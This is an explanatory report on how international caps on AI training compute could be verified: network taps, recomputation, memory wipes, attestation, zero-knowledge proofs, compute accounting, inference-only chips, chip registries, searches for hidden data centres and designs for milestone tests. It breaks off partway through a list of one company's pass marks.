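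Copper wiring is a more serious obstacle, because chips in the same rack often communicate over it and an optical splitter cannot tap it. Copying that traffic would require modified components from the chip or network manufacturers and at least a year of preparation. In Google's data centres, more than 9,000 chips can work together before any traffic reaches the links that are easiest to tap, so an entire frontier training run could take place without using those links. For such clusters, the verifier would have to rely on storage and edge traffic, which would make it much harder to confirm the compute used.

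### A device for fingerprinting everything that leaves

Even when the traffic is hashed, a prover can still hide messages in the parts that nobody can check later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world to address this. The University of Oxford's AI governance group published the design in April.

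Network equipment sends data in packets, each with a header containing addresses and other details. Some header fields can take almost any value, so they are convenient for hiding messages. The gateway overwrites these fields and sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information. Some of the new values must be random, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages too. The two sides therefore each commit to a random number, then reveal and combine the numbers, so that neither side controls the result. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets, and optical splitters let each side check the other's equipment, as in Cankaya's own design.

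Cankaya and colleagues tested the logic in a software simulation but built no hardware. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, a tiny fraction of a large data centre's traffic, though they point to existing equipment that is fast enough. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the gateway, which guards and sensors would have to ensure. Even then, it would stop only the results of secret computation from leaving, not the computation itself. On its own, it would therefore be of limited use for enforcing a training cap, since a developer could train a forbidden model and keep using it within the building.

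### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Recomputation is useful only if honest developers can expect to pass. Chips round the result of every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. With three digits of precision, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A large model performs enormous numbers of additions, and their order can depend on which part of a chip finishes first. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow.

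Honest developers will fail if the verifier insists on exact matches, but dishonest ones can hide information in any small differences it tolerates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that they could hide about 0.1 bits per token of a model's answers. In a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that adds up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining gap in their design.

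The better solution is to make the computation exactly repeatable. The developer fixes the order of the additions and records the type of chip, the software version, how it divided the model among the chips and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has written software that imitates the rounding of the original chips, so the auditors don't need the same chips as the developer. He has demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters, but it is an early version that he has not optimised for speed.

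Exact repeatability slows training a little. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a 1.6–8.2% loss of speed for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. DeepSeek has published repeatable software for its V4 model and reports very little loss of speed, according to Cankaya and colleagues. These results are encouraging, but a test on eight chips is weak evidence of how much a cluster of 100,000 would slow down.

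### Proving that memory is empty

A server may hold data that no tap has recorded, such as a half-trained model. In a memory wipe, the verifier fills the server's entire memory with random numbers, which nobody can compress, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces. If the server returns each piece correctly and quickly enough, it has no space left for anything else. The operator then reloads only software and parameters it has committed to.

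The time limit prevents the server from storing the random numbers elsewhere. A server takes about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds to read its own working memory, but 1 to 2 microseconds to fetch data from another server. Cankaya believes timing equipment could detect this difference but doesn't know of anyone who has demonstrated it over a network.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the company's first experiments, which used Nvidia's H200 chips. Amodo estimates that fully wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Wiping one GB200 compute tray, a unit that slots into a rack, would take an estimated 43 minutes without the disks. At those speeds, a weekly full wipe would take a system out of use for a seventh of the time, and a daily wipe without disks for about 3%. An operator could keep its disks outside the monitored racks, with taps recording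 everything the disks send back. A wipe during a training run would also force the developer to save and reload its work, so frequent wipes seem better suited to data centres that only serve customers.

### Attestation by secure chips

The checks so far treat the chip as untrustworthy and examine what goes in and out. Attestation instead relies on the chip to provide a signed report of what it is running. The manufacturer places a secret signing key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it hashes its firmware and then each further piece of software before running it. A verifier sends the chip a random number, which stops the operator from reusing an old answer, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes. The verifier uses the certificate to check that the signature is genuine, then compares the hashes with those of approved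 software.

Some chips can also run software in an enclave, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can neither read nor change. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending today's patchwork of these features to whole data centres. Outsiders could also check building entry records and cameras that reveal tampering. For a compute cap, the approved software might count training operations and sign the total. The verifier would learn the total and which software had run without seeing the model or the data, and nobody would have to repeat any work.

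The signature is only as reliable as the company that made the chip. A manufacturer could certify a key that is not inside any chip and use it to sign false statements, and its government might force it to. China would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, to certify the chips in American data centres honestly. The United States would have to trust Chinese manufacturers in the same way.

Inspecting the hardware does not solve this. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The circuit layout stayed the same, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The operator also physically possesses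 the chip, and researchers with physical access have repeatedly broken secure enclaves.

Rival states could design a secure chip together and watch each other manufacture it, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that custom chips fit for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. Attestation looks more useful within one country, where a regulator can inspect the manufacturer and prosecute it for fraud. An international agreement could use attestation as a supplementary check, as long as nothing important depended on it alone.

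### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust either the chip or an auditing room. The prover shows mathematically that it carried out a computation as claimed, without revealing the private inputs. Software first turns the computation into a large set of equations. The prover then encodes its solution so that one wrong value would corrupt much of the encoding. A few random checks are then enough to expose a false claim.

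The main drawback is the amount of computation the proofs require. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the same chip would do the ordinary calculation in under half a second. Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a data centre of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could rule out with 95% confidence that more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. These figures apply only to inference with a fairly small model. Training is harder to prove because it includes the backward pass and the parameter updates. Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at about 500,000 times the original computation.

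These proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. Earlier systems converted the model to whole numbers first, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one the chips had performed. That may be acceptable for a single answer, but over a training run the differences would build up, and the result would no longer match the developer's model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around both problems. Before training begins, the developer publishes a hash of its model design, training data and starting parameters. The auditor picks random samples from the data, and the developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the published plan. Throughout the run, the chips hash selected intermediate results, and network taps hash the messages between servers.

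The auditor can later challenge any step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and hands the intermediate results to the proof software. The software confirms that they match the hashes and checks a random sample of the calculations, using equations that imitate the chips' rounding. Because the software doesn't repeat the whole step, the researchers expect the proof to take roughly 100,000 times less computation than if it did. With 4,605 values checked, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the step's values is about 1 in 10^20.

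The design also suits a compute cap directly. Each proof carries a running total:

FLOP after step t = FLOP after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

The proof fails if the total exceeds the maximum the developer declared at the start. The auditor would learn that the run had stayed within its limit, and could probably infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size, but would not see the design or the data.

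The taps remain essential because without them, every hash would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The researchers would accept network cards with attestation as a temporary substitute, but consider them weaker than taps against a well-resourced state.

### The claim of 36 months

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a "deployable proof of concept" is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They expect it to slow training by a single-digit percentage. They base both estimates on a design and partial measurements, since nobody has yet run the whole system.

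| Part of the claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Exact repeatability costs 1.6–8.2% | Results for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results costs 0.5–1.5% | An estimate for optimised software; the current version costs 1.6–3.3% |
| Training a 405-billion-parameter model costs about 2–10% more | The sum of the two ranges above, applied to a much larger model |
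| Producing the proofs costs a fraction of 1% of the training budget | An estimate |
| The system can prove the backward pass | No demonstration yet, even for a model with a million parameters |

With the current hashing software, the total would be about 3–12%, slightly worse than claimed but still tolerable. The estimate also leaves out a major slowdown. Developers often divide each layer of a large model among several chips, and the existing settings that make this exactly repeatable slow communication between those chips by 64–89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to avoid this. Their estimate is based on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with layers divided this way, so the slowdown would affect even their own example.

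The paper lists 13 open problems and calls three of them critical. First, developers need a faster repeatable version of attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. Second, someone has to work out exactly how the messages on the cables correspond to the numbers in the computation. Third, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters. The researchers call this last problem the riskiest and say that failing to solve it would force them to redesign the protocol.

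The open problem presumably concerns full training in the chips' own arithmetic. Otherwise the paper would seem to contradict itself, since it elsewhere cites a proof of one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model. That system used whole-number arithmetic and updated only a small set of added parameters.

Other open problems include extending the design to mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres, all of which leading developers already use. Even if the proof of concept arrived on time, it might cover only part of how companies trained their best models in 2029. The paper makes a good case that such proofs need not be hopelessly expensive, but it gives much less reason to rely on the date, which the researchers say depends on coordinated progress on the open problems.

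### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What a successful check proves | What the verifier learns | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation with taps | The sampled records came from the declared computation | Hashes and a short verdict | About 0.01% of the data centre for parts at the edge, 0.2–1.5% for taps inside, plus auditing computers and guards | Many parts are on sale, but nobody has demonstrated the whole system |
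| Memory wiping | The server had no room for undeclared data at that moment | Nothing about the model | 43 minutes to 24 hours of lost time per wipe, on Amodo's figures | First experiments |
| Attestation | A chip with a certified key was running approved software | Which chip and software ran, and any totals they sign | Low for chips that already have the feature | On sale, but unsuitable as the only check between rivals |
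| Zero-knowledge proof | The sampled steps followed the published plan | Hashes, the declared limit and the model's approximate size | An estimated 2–10% of training, plus the taps | Inference proofs for models up to 13 billion parameters, but none for large-scale training |

Recomputation looks like the best main method for an agreement between rival states in the next few years, because its parts are the most mature and it doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chip. Its greatest weakness is the auditing environment, where computers built by the verifier handle the prover's models and data. Cankaya says that even a few leaked bits could matter there and that guarding it would require extreme caution. He recommends keeping the room small, perhaps three server racks, so that the prover can watch it closely.

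A developer that objects to such a room might prefer to wait for zero-knowledge proofs, but the parties do not have to choose at the outset. Cankaya plans to begin with the auditing computers and replace them with proofs if the proofs become practical. The taps and commitments could stay much the same. If the developer keeps its data, the verifier can also recheck old commitments with better software, so anyone who cheats has to defeat future checks as well as present ones.

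## Accounting for all other chips and finding undeclared training

A developer can pass every check on its declared runs and still break a cap with an undeclared run. That run might use time that declared runs leave free on known chips, or it might use chips the verifier does not know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that checks on chip use cover only monitored chips, so they cannot rule out training in a secret data centre.

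The verifier therefore has two jobs. At known data centres, it has to account for enough of the chips' time to show that the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden training run. It also has to look for unknown chips, using evidence from factories, sales records, satellites and people. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this second job into bringing newly made chips under monitoring and finding the ones that already exist.

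### How much of the chips' time needs an explanation

Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which the data centre keeps a registry of what each chip did, and the verifier tests the entries, for example by recomputing a sample. The operator then uses this registry to show that too few unverified chip-hours are left for a violation.

Take 100,000 H100s over 90 days, which is about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds. At 40% utilisation they could perform

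100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The share of this total that the verifier must account for is

required share = 1 − (smallest run to exclude ÷ total the chips could perform)

A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP is 3.2% of the cluster's total compute, so ruling it out requires accounting for about 97% of that total. Ruling out a run of 10^24 FLOP requires accounting for about 99.7%. The larger run would occupy the whole cluster for just under three days, and the smaller one for seven hours.

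| H100s | Possible FLOP in 90 days | Share to account for, to exclude 10^25 FLOP | Share to account for, to exclude 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 68% | 96.8% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 99.7% | 99.97% |

Making the cluster ten times larger has the same effect as lowering the cap tenfold. The rows also apply to several clusters together, since a developer could split a run across them. If ten data centres each account for 97% of their time, the remaining 3% at each could together be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

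The accounting period also matters, because a developer can save a half-trained model and continue training it three months later. A verifier that accepts 3% unexplained time every quarter leaves about 4 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained over a year. To rule out a 10^25 FLOP run over the full year, it would have to account for 99.2% of the time.

Sampling can reach these levels of precision. By the formula for random checks, about 90 successful checks rule out a false share above 3.2% with 95% confidence, and about 920 rule out one above 0.32%. But sampling tests only the entries in the registry, and hours with no entry count against the same small allowance.

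### Idle chips and uncertain utilisation

Some of those hours will be idle time. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure for an AI company, 7% of the compute is idle. That is more than twice the allowance for ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP at the 100,000-chip cluster, so the verifier would need evidence, such as power readings, that the chips reported as idle really were.

Utilisation is a bigger problem, and it affects the calculation in two places. The first is the estimated speed of the hidden run. A verifier that assumes 40% utilisation when a skilled developer could reach 60% underestimates how much training fits into the unexplained hours.

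| Utilisation of the hidden run | Share to account for, to exclude 10^25 FLOP | Share to account for, to exclude 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.5% | 99.35% |
| 40% | 96.8% | 99.68% |
| 60% | 97.8% | 99.78% |
| 100%, the chip's limit | 98.7% | 99.87% |

A cautious verifier can use the last row, at least if it also knows the number format. The extra precision raises the number of successful checks needed from about 90 to about 230 for a 10^25 FLOP run, and from about 920 to about 2,300 for a 10^24 FLOP run.

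Undeclared training could also be hidden within the declared work, and here caution doesn't help much. Suppose the developer reports honest jobs that fill all 90 days at 35% utilisation, when its chips could have done the same jobs at 40%. At 40%, the jobs would take under 79 days, leaving 11 days, enough for 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. For this cluster, each percentage point of utilisation equals about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP over the period. To exclude a run of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would need to know the best achievable utilisation to within 1.3 percentage points, and to exclude one of 10^24, to within 0.13.

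Nobody can currently predict utilisation that well, as Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2025. Timing a repeat of the declared job helps, but it shows only how fast the declared software runs, not whether faster software exists. Compute accounting on its own therefore looks plausible for caps near today's largest runs but doubtful for a cap as low as MIRI's 10^24 FLOP. Accounting can tolerate much larger errors at the higher level. A country with a million H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, so a hidden run of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, the extrapolated size of the largest runs in late 2026, would use 13% of its capacity for the year.

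### Narrow links between groups of chips

If accounting for each job is too imprecise or too intrusive, the parties can instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to limit interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between chips. In their example, a group of 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to everything outside. The outside link is fast enough for the text of requests and answers, but too slow for the gradients that groups would have to exchange to train one model together. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but not to the developer's code.

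Training requires far more outgoing traffic than serving customers does. Cankaya estimates that 256 chips serving customers send out about 96 megabytes a second, so 128 chips would need about 48. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one full set of gradients takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Sending it at 48 megabytes a second would take 4.7 hours. A training run with 100,000 such exchanges would need more than fifty years for data transfer alone.

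The margin is smaller in practice, because some training methods exchange data less often or in smaller amounts, and researchers keep improving them. Customers who want images or video rather than text would also need a faster link. The limit also doesn't prevent training inside a single group. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 228 days, though they would need more than six years for 10^25. A group of 16 H100s, the level at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft, would need about five years for 10^24. A lower cap requires smaller groups, which are less useful for serving large models.

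Reinforcement learning weakens the limit further because the answers a model generates during training are text, like its answers to customers. A link with enough bandwidth to serve customers can therefore also carry this training data.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed building the restriction into the chip. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained their working paper's "hardwired pause" to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These restrict the operations that training requires and specialise in those needed to run a finished model. They could also block any model that had not passed agreed safety tests.

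The pause would last about ten years. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion piece about the same work, that it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Production of training-capable chips would stop first, then production of inference-only chips would grow, and finally the older chips would go out of service. Neither the interview nor the opinion piece gives dates for these steps. The English version in Mint adds that scientists could keep some training-capable chips in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and transparent research.

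The plan rests on several assumptions:

- The United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other is pausing.
- A handful of governments control the supply of advanced chips, because the machines, mirrors and materials for making them come from very few companies.
- Inspectors can find and register the vast majority of existing chips, and control them until the new ones replace them.
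- Any violation that matters is enormous. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he notes that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI.

If the last assumption holds, inspectors need not find every rack of chips. The arithmetic above supports that assumption for a cap near the frontier.

Chips of roughly the right kind already exist. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds a model's parameters permanently into a chip's circuits, and The Next Platform (2026) reports that it spent only $30 million on research and development before its launch. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the first product contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and the company claims it produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Nobody had published independent tests at the time. Frontier models are far larger, and even Llama 3.1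 405B would need about fifty such chips at the same density. Companies also replace their models so often that a chip tied to one model soon loses its value, but the three Berkeley authors expect a pause to remove this drawback.

One advantage of the plan over an ordinary pause is that the stock of training-capable chips stops growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two leading AI powers, finds that if compute keeps growing while both sides comply, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond even though neither side's models have improved. Krueger (2026) also argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that stopping AI means targeting the chips.

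### Would a hardwired pause hold?

Reinforcement learning is the most serious technical difficulty, because generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. Inference-only chips might therefore do most of the computation in a reinforcement-learning run, while far fewer old chips update the parameters.

How much this matters depends on the chip's design. A chip that runs any model would considerably help someone break the agreement. A chip that runs only approved models cannot produce practice answers from a model that changes after every update, as most reinforcement learning requires. Building the parameters into the circuits seems safest, though even the Taalas chip has some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that modify a model's behaviour. Any inference chip can also use an approved model to generate synthetic data for training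 a different one. The agreement would therefore need rules on adapters and on where the output goes, as well as on the chips.

Models can also improve without further training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that rules aimed at the scale of pre-training become less effective as companies turn to "reasoning" during inference. Cheap, fast inference chips would encourage this shift. A pause on training would then slow progress but not stop it, although a fixed model presumably gains less and less from additional reasoning.

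Better algorithms are a problem over ten years rather than two. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of about 10,000 in a decade. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP today would then take 1.6 × 10^23, and a thousand H100s could train it in about five days. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. But even if the compute needed halved only every two years, 10,000 H100s could train the model in about five months by the end of the decade.

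Fithian and Holliday think the hardest part may be political willingness. Anthropic's Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. The Berkeley proposal partly answers Amodei, since it depends on Chinese participation and proof of compliance. But Fithian says the tools for verifying that existing chips are not being used for training are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. Until inference-only chips have replaced the old ones, a hardwired pause needs the same compute accounting as any other cap.

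*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for when nobody trusts the accounting. States would switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware has no power. This is easy to check but expensive, because it also ends the inference that customers pay for.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would look for unknown chips mainly by tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. The supply chain is narrow, the chips are closer to the activity the agreement restricts, and distributed training could let many separate data centres act as one.

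A chip registry records the serial number, owner and location of every chip covered by the agreement. Inspectors at the factory can create the entry for each new chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. If a factory refuses inspection, the parties can stop its supplies or halt its production. Tracking new chips would become harder if less advanced chips were ever enough for a violation, because a state could secretly build the simpler factories that make them. With reliable tracking of new chips, the parties would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts.

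That first census would start from incomplete records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million could be traced to an owning company. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and worked together, they could perform 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than even the loosest proposed ban allows. A million missing chips probably don't belong to one owner, but no one could prove that from the registry alone.

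Sales and tax records should reduce the gap. Fithian points out that a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment has a strong reason to report the purchase to the American tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. But this incentive does little to expose a government that is hiding its own purchases.

After the census, the verifier has to know that the chips stay where they are. Inspectors can count them and install cameras, and Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if states allowed it. Alternatively, a chip can help prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a random number to sign with its secret key, as in attestation, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres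 of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Several servers together can narrow the location to a region without revealing the exact building.

The check works only if the secret key stays protected, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. It also requires new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one. If a registered chip did not respond, inspectors would at least know where to look first, though the chip might have broken down.

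### Looking for hidden data centres

A data centre's cooling equipment is usually on the roof or beside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how visible it is for data centres of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total speed).

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. That combination is unusual, since in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

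Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of about 10 megawatts comes from one open-source analysis, in which a classifier for satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The true limit may be lower, because four sites are very few and intelligence agencies have better images. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberate concealment could leave sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undiscovered, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

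The next table sets these findings beside the time each site would need for a forbidden run at 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP | Visible to satellites if not concealed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 292 days | 8 years | 800 years | No distinctive sign |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 292 days | 80 years | Hard to tell from other buildings |
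| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Mostly |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 292 days | Yes |

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is therefore fairly safe against a single hidden site too small for satellites to find, but a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month. If a developer can combine small sites effectively, ten sites of 1,000 chips could train at the speed shown in the 10,000 row, while each would still be as hard to see as any other 1,000-chip site.

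Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images but also show only the outside of buildings, and a state can refuse aircraft access to its airspace. Electricity records can show a data centre's high load, which barely changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, so investigators would have to rule them out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, which is few enough to examine one by one. But a load of 0.1 megawatts would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Investigators would also need electricity companies to share their records, and the government of a cheating state may own those companies.

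### Inspectors, informants and overlapping checks

A challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, can confirm or rule out suspicions raised by satellite images, but only if someone already suspects the site and the state lets the inspectors in. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies with read-only access to messages, code and records of compute use. They might notice that staff or results had come from somewhere undeclared, but the company's own monitoring systems would not cover a secret site run by someone else.

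Whistleblowers can report things that sensors can't detect, such as the purpose of a training run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective because they have strong precedents and can check many kinds of claim. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If each person involved has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of exposure, while one with 20 people has an 18% chance. Real decisions to report are not independent, and fear of punishment may silence everyone at once, so the figures illustrate only that smaller projects are easier to hide. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept communications without anyone's permission, but they may be reluctant to reveal how they know something, which makes it harder to convince other governments.

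Each of these methods has gaps, so Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had only a 30% chance of detecting a violation, and the layers really were independent, six of them together would detect it with a probability of

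1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%

Monitoring devices do not help at an undeclared site. If only the three layers that rely on people worked there, the probability would fall to 66%. The framework is strongest for known data centres, where all six layers can operate.

### What a state can refuse

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) classifies methods by the access they require. Some need little or no help from the suspected state, others need its permission, and others depend on rules about the hardware. The distinction matters most when relations are bad, because a government that has begun to cheat can withdraw its permission.

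| Method | Does it need the inspected state's consent? | How well does it cope with small or scattered sites? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking production | No, if the chips come from factories in other participating states | Well for new chips, but it misses those made before tracking began |
| Sales and tax records | Yes for domestic records, no for sellers' records abroad | Less well, because small purchases attract less attention |
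| On-chip location checks | Yes, to install them and keep them connected | Well, because every chip answers separately |
| Site inspections | Yes | Only if inspectors know or suspect the site |
| Satellite images | No | Poorly below about 10 megawatts |
| Aircraft | Yes, for access to airspace | Poorly, for the same reason as satellites |
| Electricity records | Usually, through the electricity companies | Poorly at 1 megawatt and hardly at all at 0.1 |
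| Intelligence | No | Less well, because there are fewer people and messages to trace |
| Whistleblowers | Not for secret reports, but yes for legal protection and interviews | Less well, because fewer people know |

Most methods that work without a state's consent can detect only large sites. A cap near today's frontier could still be verified during a period of poor cooperation, because a violation would need a site big enough for satellites to find. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would depend on registries, location checks and inspections from the first day, and a state that expelled the inspectors could finish a forbidden run within weeks. An agreement with a low cap would therefore need to treat withdrawing access as itself a violation.

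## How to check that a milestone has been met

A milestone needs to specify what the system must detect, on which chips and how reliably, and who will judge the result. "Verification works by 2028" specifies none of these. A supplier could present a demonstration on a few chips as success, a government that disliked the agreement could dismiss it as failure, and neither would be lying. A dispute over one milestone would also delay every later stage.

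### The six parts of a milestone

The parties can avoid most of these arguments by writing down six things before anyone runs a test: the claim and its date, the equipment it covers, the pass mark, the tester, the evidence the tester will publish, and the consequence of failure. The table lists them for a system that looks for undeclared training at known data centres, using example figures.

| Part | Specimen |
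|---|---|
| Claim | By 30 June 2028, the system detects any undeclared training job that occupies at least 10% of a cluster for a day |
| Equipment | A cluster of 1,024 H100s in a named data centre, doing ordinary work for customers |
| Pass mark | The system catches all of 59 hidden jobs within a week of each, and raises no false alarms in 3 million checks of honest work |
| Tester | A red team that both parties choose and pay, working to a plan the supplier has not seen |
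| Published evidence | All results within 60 days, including failures; details of security flaws follow once engineers have repaired them |
| Consequence of failure | The parties rely on chip counts and a cap on cluster speed, and repeat the test after six months |

If the text left out any part, an inadequate system could pass. If it did not name the equipment, the supplier could test on an idle cluster, where an extra job is easy to spot. Without a limit on false alarms, a system that raised an alarm every day would catch all 59 jobs. A supplier that knew the test plan could tune its system to detect only those jobs.

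### How many trials are enough

The figure of 59 comes from the formula for random checks, applied here to hidden jobs. For a system that misses 5% of them, the chance of catching 59 out of 59 is

0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%

A system with a miss rate of 5% or more has less than a one-in-twenty chance of making 59 detections in 59 trials. That result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. If the pass mark allows a few misses, the test needs more trials.

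| Misses allowed | Trials to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The shortest test, which requires catching 59 out of 59 hidden jobs, often fails good systems. A system that misses only 1% of hidden jobs has a 55% chance of passing. A test with 124 trials and two misses allowed raises that chance to 87% and is just as strict with bad systems.

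The parties have to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose a supplier misses one job out of 59, asks for 34 more trials and then claims to have met the standard of one miss in 93. If this were allowed, a system with a 5% miss rate would pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of under 5% with a fixed number of trials. Unpublished attempts raise the chance of a false pass even more. A supplier that privately ran the 59-trial test twenty times with the same system would have a 63% chance of getting at least one perfect score, which it could then publish.

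The trials must also be independent, which is the hardest condition to meet. Fifty-nine repetitions of one attack show only how well the system handles that attack. An average over many kinds of attack can also mislead, because a real cheat would practise on a copy of the equipment and use whichever attack works best. A system that always catches ten kinds of attack but never catches an eleventh would have a high average, yet give almost no protection against such a cheat. A stricter pass mark would require enough detections for each kind of attack separately.

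### Lucid's sixteen chips

The plan in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* comes close to meeting the six-part test. Over 18 months, the company intends to fit monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute that runs clusters for domestic users. The servers will run live workloads throughout. The system is supposed to support claims about where the chips are, what jobs they are doing, and which model they have loaded.

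Several devices supply the evidence. A small control board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs the power readings. The processors attest which software and model they are running. A programmable network card limits and measures the traffic without keeping its contents. A separate computer inside the cluster compares this evidence with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the previous one, so that nobody can remove one without detection.

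Lucid has published four pass marks:

- The estimate of compute from power readings is within 10% of H100 benchmarks.
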